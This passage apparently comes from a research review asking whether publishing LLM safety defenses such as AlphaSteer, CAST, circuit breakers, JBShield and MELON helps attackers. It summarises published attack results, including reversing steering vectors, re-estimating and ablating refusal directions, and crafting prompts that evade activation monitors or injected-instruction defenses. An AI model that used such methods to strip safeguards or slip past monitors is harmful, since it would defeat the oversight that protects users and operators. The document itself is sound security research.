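One of Sheng and colleagues' tests, which varied the steering strength λ on Llama 3.1 8B, shows what that attacker gets. At full strength, the model refused all the harmful requests in the WildGuard test set and 84% to 100% of the prompts that four versions of FlipAttack had disguised by reordering letters or words. With λ set to zero, it refused 70.5% of the WildGuard requests and 0% to 2% of the FlipAttack prompts. Those remaining refusals came from the model's original safety training, which the attacker can remove with ablation or fine-tuning.

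A maker could build the steering step into the model, so that the ordinary weights file includes r and w. This would keep people from leaving the step out by accident, but a white-box attacker could still disable it by setting either vector to zero. The attacker could also ablate r after the steering step, which would remove the steering because everything AlphaSteer adds lies along r.

The published r helps this attacker little, since they can estimate a refusal direction themselves. The detector w gives them more new information, because estimating a refusal direction does not produce it. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, which suggests that the two vectors could carry different information.

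But w is also easy to rebuild. Sheng and colleagues used public prompts and published the equations, and Canesse and colleagues built working versions for five models using partly different prompts. An attacker could do the same and get a similar detector, though its errors would probably not be identical. On Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the harmless prompts that Canesse and colleagues' version wrongly refused were mainly ones that shared the structure of a harmful prompt, and few shared only its words. Only the exact file shows which mistakes a particular detector makes. Knowing those mistakes could help someone who sends prompts to a service that runs the detector, but it is of little use to someone who can delete the detector.

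Sheng and colleagues warn that someone could train the matrix with −r as the target, to make jailbreaks easier or to plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that certain inputs trigger. Because Δ has a rank-one form, training with −r would produce exactly −Δ, so anyone with the published matrix can get the same result without retraining by making λ negative. This would push the model away from refusal on malicious prompts, with almost no push on harmless ones.

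Other work supports the idea that one vector can serve both purposes. Lee and colleagues removed refusals for chosen categories of prompts by reversing the sign of their refusal vector. *What Drives Representation Steering* (2026) adds a vector to induce refusal and subtracts the same vector to induce compliance.

Sheng and colleagues are right that a reversed matrix is possible in principle, but it would probably add little to what attackers can already do. Unlike ordinary ablation, it would leave harmless prompts alone, but ablation already does little damage to a model's other abilities. An attacker who wants the selective version can also train it directly from the published equations in a couple of minutes, so withholding the finished matrix would barely slow them down.

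### What conditional steering would disclose

Conditional Activation Steering (CAST), the method that Lee and colleagues developed, stores its components separately. Its file contains a refusal vector v, a condition vector c, a threshold θ and the direction of the comparison, so anyone with the file can read each one without doing any algebra.

Its score measures how closely the activation h lines up with its own projection onto c. For the basic formula, this works out as

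s = |c·h| / (|c||h|)

CAST's score depends only on the angle between the activation and c, and reversing c leaves it unchanged. AlphaSteer's score also grows with the length of the activation and can be negative. The larger difference is the threshold, because a published θ shows exactly where CAST switches from no steering to full steering.

The method's description also reveals that CAST checks the condition only once, while the model processes the prompt. If the prompt meets the condition, CAST adds the refusal vector for every later token. Otherwise, it doesn't check again, even if the reply becomes harmful.

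A CAST file may also reveal the operator's rules. Lee and colleagues made separate condition vectors for hate speech, legal opinions, sexual content, health advice and crime planning, and combined them into rules such as refusing hate speech or legal questions. They could also reverse a comparison to make a model refuse everything outside one subject. A company that published such vectors would show what it blocks, how it divides those subjects and how strict it is about each.

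How well the detector works depends heavily on how its makers set it up. In Lee and colleagues' tests, CAST raised the share of harmful prompts that the smallest Qwen 1.5 model refused from 45.8% to 90.7%, while the share of harmless prompts it refused rose only from 0% to 2.2%. Adding the refusal vector to every prompt made the model refuse 96.4% of the harmless ones. The test prompts came from the same two collections as the training prompts, and none were jailbreaks.

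When Sheng and colleagues tried CAST, it stopped 67% to 81% of jailbreaks on average, depending on the model, but the models scored zero on both sets of math problems. On Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers traced the zero scores to the condition score, which was in the refusal range for most math questions. Canesse and colleagues found much smaller losses with their versions of CAST. MMLU scores fell by at most 3.4 points across four models, and by only 0.07 on Llama 3.1 8B, although that model refused many more of the harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones.

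Two teams followed the same published CAST method, and one ended up with a detector that treated arithmetic as dangerous. An attacker therefore can't work out what a particular CAST detector catches from the description alone, but can from the finished vector and threshold. Someone who runs the model doesn't need this information, because they can leave out CAST as easily as AlphaSteer.

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues use an even more explicit detector. Their method, Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering (DSAS), trains a logistic classifier at each layer to tell unwanted text from neutral text. The classifier outputs a probability for every token, and DSAS scales the steering by that probability. They tested it mainly on reducing toxic language, where they report better results than CAST or AlphaSteer. They consider it an advantage that the method shows which tokens need steering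 and by how much, but anyone with the published classifier and the model could see this too.

### Null-space steering for vision-language models

NullSteer, a more recent defense, would disclose more than AlphaSteer. *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adapts AlphaSteer's approach to models that take both images and text, which attackers can jailbreak with small changes to an image. NullSteer uses the same kind of projection to protect harmless inputs but has different targets.

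AlphaSteer uses the same target, r, for every malicious activation, while NullSteer gives each one its own target, taken from the model's activations when it safely refuses a query about the same manipulated image. Zhu and colleagues also hide the most important parts of each malicious input and record how the activation changes. They treat these changes as harm directions, collect them in a matrix V and include them in the regression. Their formula replaces AlphaSteer's R with R + βV, and the columns are no longer identical.

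The rank-one argument fails because Zhu and colleagues used 96 malicious samples, so the matrix for a layer can have a rank of up to 96. A reader could extract a space of directions that the defense adds and a matching space of directions that it detects. Separating the refusal targets from the harm directions would be harder, because the matrix contains only their combined effect. It is also unclear what that mixture means, because Zhu and colleagues describe the extra term as suppressing the harm directions, but the term as written pulls the added vector toward them.

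The harm directions improved the defense only slightly. On MiniGPT-4, a 13-billion-parameter model, the attack success rate was 8.4% without them and 7.3% with them, compared with 53.6% for the undefended model. A maker worried about publishing harm directions could leave them out, which in this test raised the attack success rate by about one percentage point.

| Defense | Refusal push in the file | Detector in the file | What else a reader might learn |
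|---|---|---|---|
| CAST | One vector per steered layer | A condition vector, a threshold and the direction of comparison | Which subjects the operator blocks |
| AlphaSteer | One direction per steered layer | One vector per steered layer, with no threshold | Very little |
| DSAS | Depends on the steering method it controls | A classifier for each layer that scores every token | Which tokens trigger the steering |
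| NullSteer | Up to 96 directions per steered layer | Up to 96 directions per steered layer | Harm directions, mixed with the refusal targets |

Zhu and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew everything about the defense, including its vectors and strengths, and designed images to defeat it. Under one limit on how much the image could change, this attack succeeded 19.3% of the time on MiniGPT-4, compared with 13.6% for images made without regard to the defense and 49.1% for attacks on the undefended model. Designing images to defeat the defense therefore raised the attacker's success rate by about 6 percentage points, while running the model without the defense would have raised it by about 36.

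## Do circuit breakers hold once attackers know how they work?

Circuit breakers block some attacks on some models, but attackers have mostly beaten them with general methods that don't use knowledge of how the defense works. Unlike AlphaSteer or CAST, a circuit breaker is part of the weights, so an attacker can't simply leave it out and has to defeat it.

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced circuit breakers in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. They argued that a model trained to refuse can still write harmful text once an attacker gets it past the refusal. Their training therefore targets the activations that accompany harmful text, whatever request led to it.

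### How representation rerouting works

The main version of circuit breakers, representation rerouting, compares the frozen original model with a copy being trained as both process the same text. Let h₀ be an activation in the original and h the activation at the same place in the trained copy.

When the text is harmful, the training lowers the rerouting loss:

L(reroute) = max(0, cos(h₀, h)), where cos(h₀, h) = h₀·h / (|h₀||h|)

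The cosine is 1 when the two activations point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Suppose h₀ = (3, 4). The loss is 1 if the copy also computes (3, 4) and 0 if it computes (4, −3). If it computes (−3, −4), the cosine is −1 but the loss is still 0, so training does not push activations beyond perpendicular.

When the text is harmless, the training lowers the retain loss, which keeps the copy close to the original:

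L(retain) = |h₀ − h|

A copy that has drifted from (3, 4) to (3, 5) has a retain loss of 1. The full objective is a weighted sum:

L = α(1 − t/2T)·L(reroute) + α(t/2T)·L(retain)

Here t is the current training step, T is the total number of steps and α sets the overall strength. Only the rerouting loss counts at the start, and the two losses have equal weight by the end. For models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, training took 20 minutes on one GPU.

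The harmful examples came from a language model without safety training. Because Llama 3 refuses most harmful requests, the researchers deleted the requests and kept only the answers, to get the activations of a model that was answering. The harmless examples were ordinary conversations and innocent questions that sound dangerous. For Llama 3 they added examples of refusals, so that the model would keep refusing.

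Zou and colleagues also trained a separate version on each of six categories of harm. Each version protected best against requests similar to its training examples, and versions trained on broad categories protected other subjects better than those trained on narrow ones such as cybercrime. Attackers could therefore use a published training set to guess which subjects the defense covers poorly. Anyone who runs the model can also find this out by sending it requests on different subjects.

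The rerouting loss penalizes activations for pointing along h₀ but doesn't specify a new direction. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any direction is close to perpendicular to h₀, so nobody can tell from the equations where a particular model's harmful activations end up. But anyone with the weights can run harmful text through the model and inspect the activations. In one Llama 3 example, they turned away from their original direction while the model was still processing the start of a harmful answer. Their norms often grew much larger as well. Zou and colleagues suggest that an operator could use these changes to detect when the circuit breaker has fired, and an attacker could look for the same changes.

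### Why an attacker cannot leave it out

The training does not change the model's weight matrices directly. It adds a low-rank adapter, a pair of thin matrices whose product has the same shape as the matrix it modifies:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter with 16 columns in B and 16 rows in A holds about 131,000.

If the adapter is in a separate file, anyone can run the model without it. If the maker instead adds BA to W and publishes only the sum, W′, the defended model is an ordinary weights file with no separate adapter to leave out. An attacker can't recover W and BA from W′ alone, because many different pairs add up to the same W′.

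For this reason, a separate adapter file or the undefended original model, if a maker might publish either, would be far more useful to an attacker than the loss function. An attacker with the adapter file can subtract BA to recover W exactly, and the original model already contains W. Zou and colleagues built their defended models from Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, which were already public. Attacks on the defended versions still suggest what would happen if a maker released only a defended model.

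Zou and colleagues also used their training data to build an activation detector that stops the model when it finds signs of harmful output. On Llama 3, the better of two detectors let through an average of 6.8% of harmful requests over five tests, compared with 3.1% for rerouting. They note that the attackers in these tests didn't know about the detector and didn't try to fool it.

### The original claims and the first reassessments

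The first evaluation used harmful requests from HarmBench. HarmBench's trained classifier judged the responses, and the researchers checked its judgments by hand. The table gives attack success rates for some of the ten tests.

| Test | Llama-3-8B, undefended | Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers | Mistral-7B, undefended | Mistral-7B, circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 12.4% | 1.2% | 57.8% | 4.9% |
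| GCG | 44.5% | 2.5% | 88.7% | 11.2% |
| Attacker writes the start of the answer | 84.9% | 3.3% | 95.0% | 4.9% |
| Attacker steers the activations | 91.2% | 8.7% | 73.7% | 6.2% |
| Attacker chooses the input vectors | 80.4% | 9.6% | 92.1% | 15.7% |
| Average of all ten tests | 38.1% | 3.8% | 76.7% | 9.8% |

Scores on general ability fell by less than 1%. Zou and colleagues called the approach "attack-agnostic" because they reasoned that the activations behind a harmful answer are the same no matter which attack prompts it.

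The result for input-vector attacks was the first to be overturned. A model converts each token into a vector before the first layer processes it. In this attack, the attacker searches directly for vectors that make the model comply, whether or not they correspond to real tokens. Zou and colleagues described the assumption that an attacker can do this as unrealistically strong. It is unrealistic for someone typing into a chat window, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can set its input vectors.

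Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, repeated that test on both released models. With a few simple changes to the attack and no further tuning, they raised its success rate from 9.6% on Llama and 15.7% on Mistral to 100% on both.

Schwinn and Geisler's attack also has a 100% success rate on ordinary models, so it does not depend on a weakness specific to circuit breakers. The original test used a weak version of a general attack. Schwinn and Geisler say the released code and models reduced their work, so publication did help them, but their attack needed no insight into the defense.

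*Breaking Circuit Breakers*, another outside test, appeared within days of the release. It reports that the model was moderately vulnerable to attacks such as GCG, which search for input that makes the model begin its answer with a chosen phrase. The testers knew which kind of phrase the original evaluation had used, and they got better results by aiming for a different kind. The model was severely vulnerable to the testers' own white-box method, which uses the model's internal activations to guide its search. This method broke the model easily, even when the testers required the resulting prompt to read as fluent text.

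The same test found a larger increase in refusals than the original paper had. Refusals rose from 4% to 38.5% on a large collection of harmless prompts that sound risky. Zou and colleagues had measured a rise from 2.2% to 6.2% on ordinary user conversations. Both results could be right, because prompts that sound risky are much more likely to trigger the defense.

### Three tests of increasing effort

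None of these attacks tried to edit the defense out of the weights. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, did, while comparing existing defenses with their own, which misleads attackers about where refusal lies. Their attacker has the defended weights but not the original, knows that a defense is present, and does no fine-tuning. They used three tests:

- **Single ablation.** The attacker ablates one refusal direction per layer.
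- **Automated weight editing.** A freely available program tries many versions of the ablation, keeps a permanent change to the weights, and needs no expertise from its user.
- **Repeated re-estimation.** After one ablation, the attacker estimates a new direction from the model's changed activations, removes that too, and continues for up to eight rounds. The score is the success rate in the best round.

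They ran all three on the Llama-3-8B model that Zou and colleagues had released.

| Test | Undefended | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests, no attack | 3.8% | 11.3% |
| Single ablation | 85.1% | 1.1% |
| Automated weight editing | 88.7% | 24.0% |
| Repeated re-estimation | 73% | 75% |

Single ablation fails because the defense does not depend on refusal alone. When the attacker removes the refusal, the model starts to produce a harmful answer, but the rerouted activations disrupt it, as Zou and colleagues intended.

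Repeating the attack quickly defeats the circuit breaker. The success rate was 0% in the first round, 32% in the second and 75% in the third. Each round takes about two minutes on one GPU, so the circuit breaker delayed this attacker by a few minutes. The model remained usable, with its score on a ten-point test of conversation falling from 7.73 before the attack to 7.11 in the third round.

Rerouting might explain why repetition works. It makes harmful and harmless text produce very different activations, and the attacker's estimate is the average difference between the two. Muhamed and colleagues saw something similar with a simpler edit that also redirects harmful activations. A linear boundary could still separate harmful from harmless activations after the edit, and an attack using a re-estimated direction succeeded 86% of the time. They also call this edit representation rerouting,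 but it is a different method from the trained circuit breaker, so the 86% doesn't belong in the table above.

The 75% probably overstates how often the attack produced useful harmful answers. The first three rows average the verdicts of three judges, but the last relies on one, the safety classifier LlamaGuard-2. Before any attack, LlamaGuard-2 scored the circuit-breaker model at 32% and the undefended model at 2%. A classifier could label a reply as harmful if it begins as an answer and then becomes incoherent, so some of the 75% may be broken text. Still, the jump from 0% to 75% between rounds is too large to dismiss.

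The choice of judge may also explain some other differences from the original paper's results. Muhamed and colleagues measured a 32.1% success rate for PAIR, an attack in which a language model keeps rewriting the request, while Zou and colleagues had reported 7.5%. Their results for GCG are close, at 3.8% and 2.5% respectively.

### Circuit breakers on other models

A developer who reads about a defense will want to apply it to a different model. Muhamed and colleagues trained circuit breakers on five more models and repeated the single-ablation test, which the released Llama model had passed.

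| Model | Single ablation, undefended | Single ablation, circuit breakers | Plain requests, undefended | Plain requests, circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-1.5-9B | 84.9% | 0.0% | 27.0% | 50.3% |
| GLM-4-9B | 87.0% | 6.5% | 26.1% | 8.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 86.3% | 35.2% | 40.6% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 66.5% | 65.0% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.7% | 77.6% | 8.5% | 10.7% |

The defense made almost no difference on Gemma and little on Qwen. The ordinary attack still works on both models, so an attacker would need no special knowledge or second round.

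Yi's defense looks perfect in the ablation columns, but the defended model answered half of the harmful requests without any ablation, nearly twice as many as the undefended model. An attacker would get more harmful answers from the defended model by leaving it unmodified.

These numbers come from a reproduction of the method by Muhamed and colleagues, who used different training data from Zou and colleagues and applied the loss at different layers. They tried only three to five settings for each model, compared with 30 trials per model for their own defense. To make the comparison fairer, they trained for twice as long when the best setting still allowed more than 50% success, and they also had Claude Opus 4.6 propose further settings, none of which did better. The results for Gemma and Qwen could still reflect poor settings rather than a limit of the method.

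### Do default settings understate the method?

Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give some evidence on this from a larger benchmark in *INSEP*. They retrained seven defenses, including circuit breakers and one of their own, on eight models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. They ran each defense at its published default settings and attacked it in five ways. Four attacks edit the weights to remove refusal, and in the fifth the attacker writes the start of the answer. A trained classifier scored the harm of each response from 0 to 1.

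On Qwen2.5-7B, harm after ablation was 0.797 with circuit breakers and 0.801 without. For three of the other attacks, scores for the defended and undefended models differed by at most 0.006. The automated weight editor did slightly better against the defended model, at 0.909 compared with 0.847. The scores for coherent and direct answers were the same to three decimal places. Even a defense that works badly usually has some noticeable effect on the model, so these results suggest that training at the default settings barely changed this one.

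Brugere and colleagues combine their measurements into one score:

composite = (1 − harm) × min(coherence, directness, 1 − over-refusal) × min(1, MMLU / original MMLU)

Harm is the average over the five attacks, and over-refusal is the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses. Because the composite score is a product, a defense can't score well by making the model useless. For circuit breakers on Qwen2.5-7B, average harm was 0.517, the lowest quality measure was 0.950, and MMLU did not fall. The composite is therefore (1 − 0.517) × 0.950 × 1 = 0.459, slightly below the undefended model's 0.471.

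The results for all eight models show a pattern that the average hides.

| Model | Composite, undefended | Composite, circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.376 | 0.766 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.251 | 0.583 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.618 | 0.669 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.527 | 0.539 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.512 | 0.512 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.660 | 0.648 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.470 | 0.459 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.339 | 0.326 |
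| Average | 0.469 | 0.563 |

Circuit breakers had the best average of any defense except the benchmark's own. Nearly all of that gain came from Llama and Mistral, the two families for which Zou and colleagues chose their settings. The average gain across the other six models was less than 0.01. The defense also degraded Mistral's output, and more than a third of the defended model's responses were incoherent.

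So a supporter of circuit breakers can reasonably reply that the default settings fit two families of models and that a competent developer would adjust them for any other. Brugere and colleagues tested this by training 100 versions of the defense on Qwen2.5-7B with different settings. The best version had a composite score of 0.763. Neither of the other two factors in that score can exceed 1, so the version's average harm was at most 0.237, less than half its value at the defaults.

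The reply is right about Qwen2.5-7B and probably explains some of the failures that Muhamed and colleagues found on other models. But 0.763 is the best of 100 attempts, so it slightly overstates how well the method works. It is also an average over five attacks, and an attacker needs only one that works.

Tuning can't explain the failure on Llama-3-8B, because re-estimation defeated the model that Zou and colleagues had tuned and released themselves.

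The benchmark's best result for circuit breakers has a similar weakness. On Llama-3.2-1B, the most harmful of the usual ablation attacks produced harm of 0.286, compared with 0.832 on the undefended model. Those attacks estimated the refusal direction at a single token position. When Brugere and colleagues let the attacker choose among several positions, worst-case harm rose to 0.776, almost the same as the 0.795 they measured on the undefended model. The attacker needed no new idea, because Arditi and colleagues had already searched over positions in their original work on ordinary models.

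Fine-tuning also removes the benefit. After brief training on harmful examples, the circuit-breaker version of Llama-3.2-1B had a harm score of 0.705, compared with 0.727 for the undefended model. None of the other defenses did much better. At least for a small model, this supports Casper and colleagues' expectation that fine-tuning can undo any kind of safeguard.

### What did the attackers need to know?

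In most of these cases, the attackers needed to know very little about the defense. Schwinn and Geisler's attack, repeated re-estimation, the search over token positions and fine-tuning also work on models without circuit breakers, so an attacker could run any of them without knowing what kind of defense a model had. On Gemma and Qwen, the attacker would succeed with the most common method and might never notice the defense.

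The clearest use of specific knowledge is in *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, where the testers changed the phrase the attack aimed for. They were exploiting a detail of how the makers had tested the defense. If the makers had published the equations without the evaluation, they would have hidden that detail, but other researchers could not have judged the original claims.

Knowing that a model has circuit breakers could still save an attacker time. An attacker who sees the first ablation produce nonsense might give up, while one who has read Muhamed and colleagues would try again. On Llama-3-8B this would save only a few failed experiments, since a full eight-round attack takes at most about 20 minutes. Benchmark results can also help attackers find badly protected models. Brugere and colleagues acknowledge that their findings are of some use to an attacker choosing a target, but argue that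 withholding them would leave people relying on defenses that don't work.

No controlled experiment has measured how much the circuit-breaker paper helps attackers, but results from generic attacks suggest limits. Where these attacks already succeed as often on the defended model as on the undefended one, knowledge of the defense could reduce the effort an attack takes but could hardly raise its success rate. It could help more where circuit breakers held up better, as they did against the automated weight editor on Llama-3-8B and, after tuning, on Qwen2.5-7B. An attack built specifically to undo rerouting might succeed more often in those cases, but none of these studies tried one.

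## Does knowing the defense help someone who can only send prompts?

Knowing the defense can help someone who can only send prompts a great deal. An attacker who runs their own copy of the model can edit the weights or leave out the detector, but someone using a hosted copy has to find a prompt that gets past the defense. In the clearest test so far, prompts got past a published detector for 47 of 100 harmful requests when the attack used the detector's details, and for 6 when it ignored them.

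### Rehearsing at home

When a host's model and detector are both public, an attacker can test prompts on their own copies first, so the host sees less of the attack. Suppose one candidate prompt in 50 both produces a harmful answer and escapes the detector. An attacker who tests on the live service will send about 49 failures before one works, and each failure that sets off the detector gives the host a reason to close the account. With copies of the model and detector, the attacker can run those tests privately and send the host only the prompt that worked.

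Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* that a prompt that evades an exact copy of a deterministic detector will also evade the original. The attacker's copy of the model also has to match the host's. If the host has fine-tuned or compressed the model, its activations will be slightly different, so some prompts that worked on the copy may fail. The same reasoning applies to the linear detector inside an AlphaSteer matrix.

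An attacker can use the detector's score to see which failed attempts came close to evading it. Nasr and colleagues tested four detectors that read text rather than activations, and gave their search the detector's confidence score after each attempt. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the protected model, the search succeeded at least 90% of the time against three of the detectors and 71% of the time against the fourth. A host can hide this score, but users can compute it themselves if the detector is public.

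| Part of the hosted system | Can the host keep it secret? | Can the host change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | No | Only by switching to another model |
| Directions and thresholds | Yes, but an attacker can compute similar ones from public prompts | Easily, by recalibrating |
| The host's own fine-tuning | Yes | Yes, by training again |
| A random key built into the model | Yes | Yes, by training again |

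Changing a part after a leak works better when the attacker has nothing else to practice on. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Post-breach Recovery*, studied image classifiers whose weights an attacker steals. Their system replaces the stolen version with a slightly different one and filters out inputs designed against the old one. It could do this for 7 to 10 thefts before the attacks worked again. But they assume the attacker can't easily get a similar model elsewhere, which is false when the host uses an open-weight model.

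### What JBShield detects

The best evidence on this kind of attacker concerns JBShield, a detector that Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *JBShield*, built for open-weight models. It looks for two signals in the activations at a prompt's last token. The "toxic concept" separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and the "jailbreak concept" separates jailbreaks from plain harmful requests. Each signal has its own score:

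s₁ = cos(h₁ − μ(harmless), v₁), s₂ = cos(h₂ − μ(harmful), v₂)

Here h₁ and h₂ are the prompt's activations at two layers, each μ is the mean activation over a group of reference prompts, and v₁ and v₂ are the directions for the two concepts. JBShield flags a prompt only if both scores reach their thresholds. A plain harmful request should reach only the first threshold, and JBShield relies on the model to refuse it.

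When JBShield detects these signals, a second component steers the model by adding the toxic direction to its activations and subtracting the jailbreak direction, so that the model is more likely to recognize the harm and less likely to comply.

Calibrating JBShield for one type of jailbreak takes 30 harmless prompts, 30 harmful prompts and 30 jailbreaks. Across nine types of jailbreak and five models, it detected jailbreaks with an average accuracy of 95%, and its steering component cut the average attack success rate from 61% to 2%. The researchers published their code and data, and ran three adaptive attacks on each model, with 50 prompts per attack. The highest success rate was 18%, on Vicuna-7B, and no attack succeeded on Llama-3-8B.

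### What happened when others attacked it

In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) repeated the adaptive test on Llama-3-8B. They designed their own attacks because the original paper does not describe its adaptive attacks in detail and they found no public code for them.

Their attacker knows the model's weights and everything about the detector, including the reference activations, the concept directions and the thresholds. The attacker can only add text to the end of a request, with at most 600 search steps per request. An attack succeeds if the detector does not flag the prompt and the judge from SORRY-Bench, a safety benchmark, rates the answer unsafe.

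Derya and Sunar tried three kinds of attack, each on 100 harmful requests from HarmBench. The table shows the best result for each.

| Attack | Requests for which the search produced a prompt | Reported success rate | Successes out of 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakens refusal, ignores the detector | 98 | 6.1% | 6 |
| Evades the detector only | 94 | 50.0% | 47 |
| Does both | 88 | 53.4% | 47 |

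The reported rates leave out requests for which the search produced no prompt. If all 100 requests are counted, the last two attacks have the same rate, so nearly all of the improvement over the first attack came from using details of the detector.

JBShield detected ordinary GCG attacks on Llama-3-8B with 98% accuracy, but it caught none of the prompts from the combined attack. It flags a prompt only when both scores reach their thresholds, so an attacker needs to lower only one. The other score stayed above its threshold for all of these prompts. The attack took only about 40 search steps on average.

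The steering component helped somewhat. With it in place, the combined attack's success rate fell to 30.7%, or 27 of the 100 requests.

Derya and Sunar also recalibrated JBShield with between 10 and 50 prompts of each kind, which changes its directions and thresholds. The attack still succeeded 43.6% to 64.1% of the time, so recalibrating does not fix the weakness if the attacker learns the new values. But they designed new prompts against each version and did not test whether prompts made for one version also work on another, so the results don't show whether a host would benefit from keeping its own calibration secret.

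### A replacement that held up better

Derya and Sunar propose a new detector, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It measures the cosine similarity between a prompt's activations and the refusal direction at three layers and the last five tokens, which gives a list of 15 numbers, f. From 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts, it learns what these lists usually look like in each group. It then measures how unusual a new prompt is:

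d(f) = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

This is the Mahalanobis distance, where μ is a group's average list and Σ records how much the numbers vary and which ones tend to move together. For a single number, it is the distance from the average in standard deviations. If a group averages 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.05, a prompt that scores 0 is 4 standard deviations away.

RTV computes the distance to both groups and flags the prompt if both distances exceed a threshold. An ordinary harmful request passes because it resembles the harmful group, so the model itself then has to refuse it. RTV flags a jailbreak if it resembles neither group.

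RTV caught all 164 of the prompts designed against JBShield that Derya and Sunar tested, using a threshold that flags about 5% of ordinary prompts. It caught 81% when the limit on flagged ordinary prompts was tightened to 1%. Derya and Sunar designed RTV after studying how such prompts differ from ordinary ones, so these results provide little evidence about how it would handle new attacks.

On other jailbreaks, RTV caught every prompt in five of nine standard types, but only 72% of those from AutoDAN, which evolves prompts by trial and error, and 58% of those from PAIR. JBShield's accuracy on AutoDAN and PAIR was 97% and 77%, but it was calibrated on examples of each type and RTV was not.

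Derya and Sunar then attacked RTV with full knowledge of its measurements, statistics and threshold. The better of two attacks succeeded on 7% of requests and took about 515 search steps on average, 13 times as many as the attack on JBShield. Getting the model to comply was easy, but nearly all of the prompts that did so set off the detector. The researchers think the attacker's two goals conflict because a prompt that suppresses refusal changes the activations that have to look normal.

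This is good evidence that a detector can remain useful after its makers publish everything about it. But the makers ran the test themselves, on one model, and JBShield's makers had reported 0% on that model before anyone else tested their defense. Derya and Sunar acknowledge that attackers with more access than a hosted user have evaded related activation detectors, and that they have not tested RTV against such attacks. The limit of 600 steps also matters, since Nasr and colleagues argue that a defense should not count as secure if a day's work on ordinary hardware can break it.

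A separate team, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), found a similar pattern in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*. They attacked HiddenDetect, which compares a prompt's activations with a refusal vector. Their attack used full knowledge of the detector and produced undetected harmful answers 78% of the time on Llama 2 7B and 90% on Vicuna-7B. These figures imply that HiddenDetect caught at most about 4% of the attack prompts, although its threshold was set to flag 5% of harmless ones. The team's own detector tracks which harmless prompts a new prompt most resembles from layer to layer. On Vicuna, it still caught 85% of prompts designed to evade it, but again only its makers have run that test.

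### The record in image classification and language models

For years, defenses have passed their makers' adaptive tests and then failed someone else's. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined 13 defenses for image classifiers from leading machine-learning conferences. Nearly all the makers had tested against adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues got past every defense and reduced most of the defended classifiers to the accuracy of an undefended one.

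"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" developed its attacks by reading each defense's paper for possible weaknesses and then studying the source code, which was public or available on request for all 13 defenses. Its attacks were usually simpler than the ones the defenses' makers had tried, but no single strategy would have worked on every defense. Publication clearly helped, because an attacker without the papers and code would have had to guess which strategy to use.

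The closest counterpart for language models is a test of 12 defenses by Nasr and colleagues, in which the attackers were also well informed. In one attack, the researchers gave a language model the methodology section of each defense's paper, and it learned by trial and error to write attack prompts. This attack succeeded on every HarmBench request against circuit breakers, without touching the weights or activations.

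They also held a competition in which more than 500 people tried to hijack AI agents by planting instructions in the data the agents read. They did not tell participants that some of the agents had defenses. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios where the researchers could compare people with an automated search, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. Hundreds of people may have tried each scenario, so the result shows that enough persistence can make up for not knowing the defense, but not how much effort that knowledge would have saved.

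### Informed and uninformed attackers on the same defense

A few studies compare attacks with and without knowledge of the same defense. Nasr and colleagues did so with MELON, which protects agents against instructions planted in the data they read. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent still takes the same actions, the instructions for them must have come from the data. On Llama 3.3 70B, an automated search for attacks succeeded 76% of the time with no explicit knowledge of MELON. When given the paper and the implementation, it succeeded 95% of the time, close to the 100% it achieved with no defense.

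Aremu and colleagues tested whether a secret can remove this advantage. They fine-tune the hosted model so that its activations line up with a random direction whenever it writes something harmful. A secret key determines the direction, and a detector checks for it. The attacker knows the method and has the original model, but not the key or the fine-tuned weights. The weights have to stay secret as well as the key, because someone who had them could probably find the direction by comparing activations on harmful and harmless answers.

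For comparison, they trained an ordinary activation detector on the same data and layers, without a key. They set both detectors to flag 1% of harmless answers and measured the evasion rate, the share of harmful answers that a detector misses. When AutoDAN could test prompts against a copy of the ordinary detector during its search, that detector's evasion rate rose from 75% to 93%. When it tested prompts against a version of the keyed detector with the wrong key, the keyed detector's evasion rate fell from 68% to 37%, perhaps because the search selected prompts that suited the wrong key.

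But the key did not make the detector reliable. If each attempt has a 37% chance of escaping notice, there is about a 90% chance that at least one of five independent attempts will escape. The host would probably catch some of the others, but that helps only if it can then stop the attacker.

| Defense | Measure | Attack ignores the defense | Attack uses its details | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
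| JBShield | Attack success | 6.1% | 53.4% | Derya and Sunar |
| RTV | Attack success | 0% | 7% | Derya and Sunar |
| MELON | Attack success | 76% | 95% | Nasr and colleagues |
| Activation detector without a key | Evasion | 75% | 93% | Aremu and colleagues |
| Activation detector with a secret key | Evasion | 68% | 37% (all details except the key and fine-tuned weights) | Aremu and colleagues |

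How much attackers gain from knowing a defense varies widely. The gain was largest for JBShield, which stopped uninformed attacks well but had a simple weakness. MELON left less room for improvement because the uninformed attack already worked most of the time. In the tests of AlphaSteer and NullSteer, knowing the defense made only a small difference.

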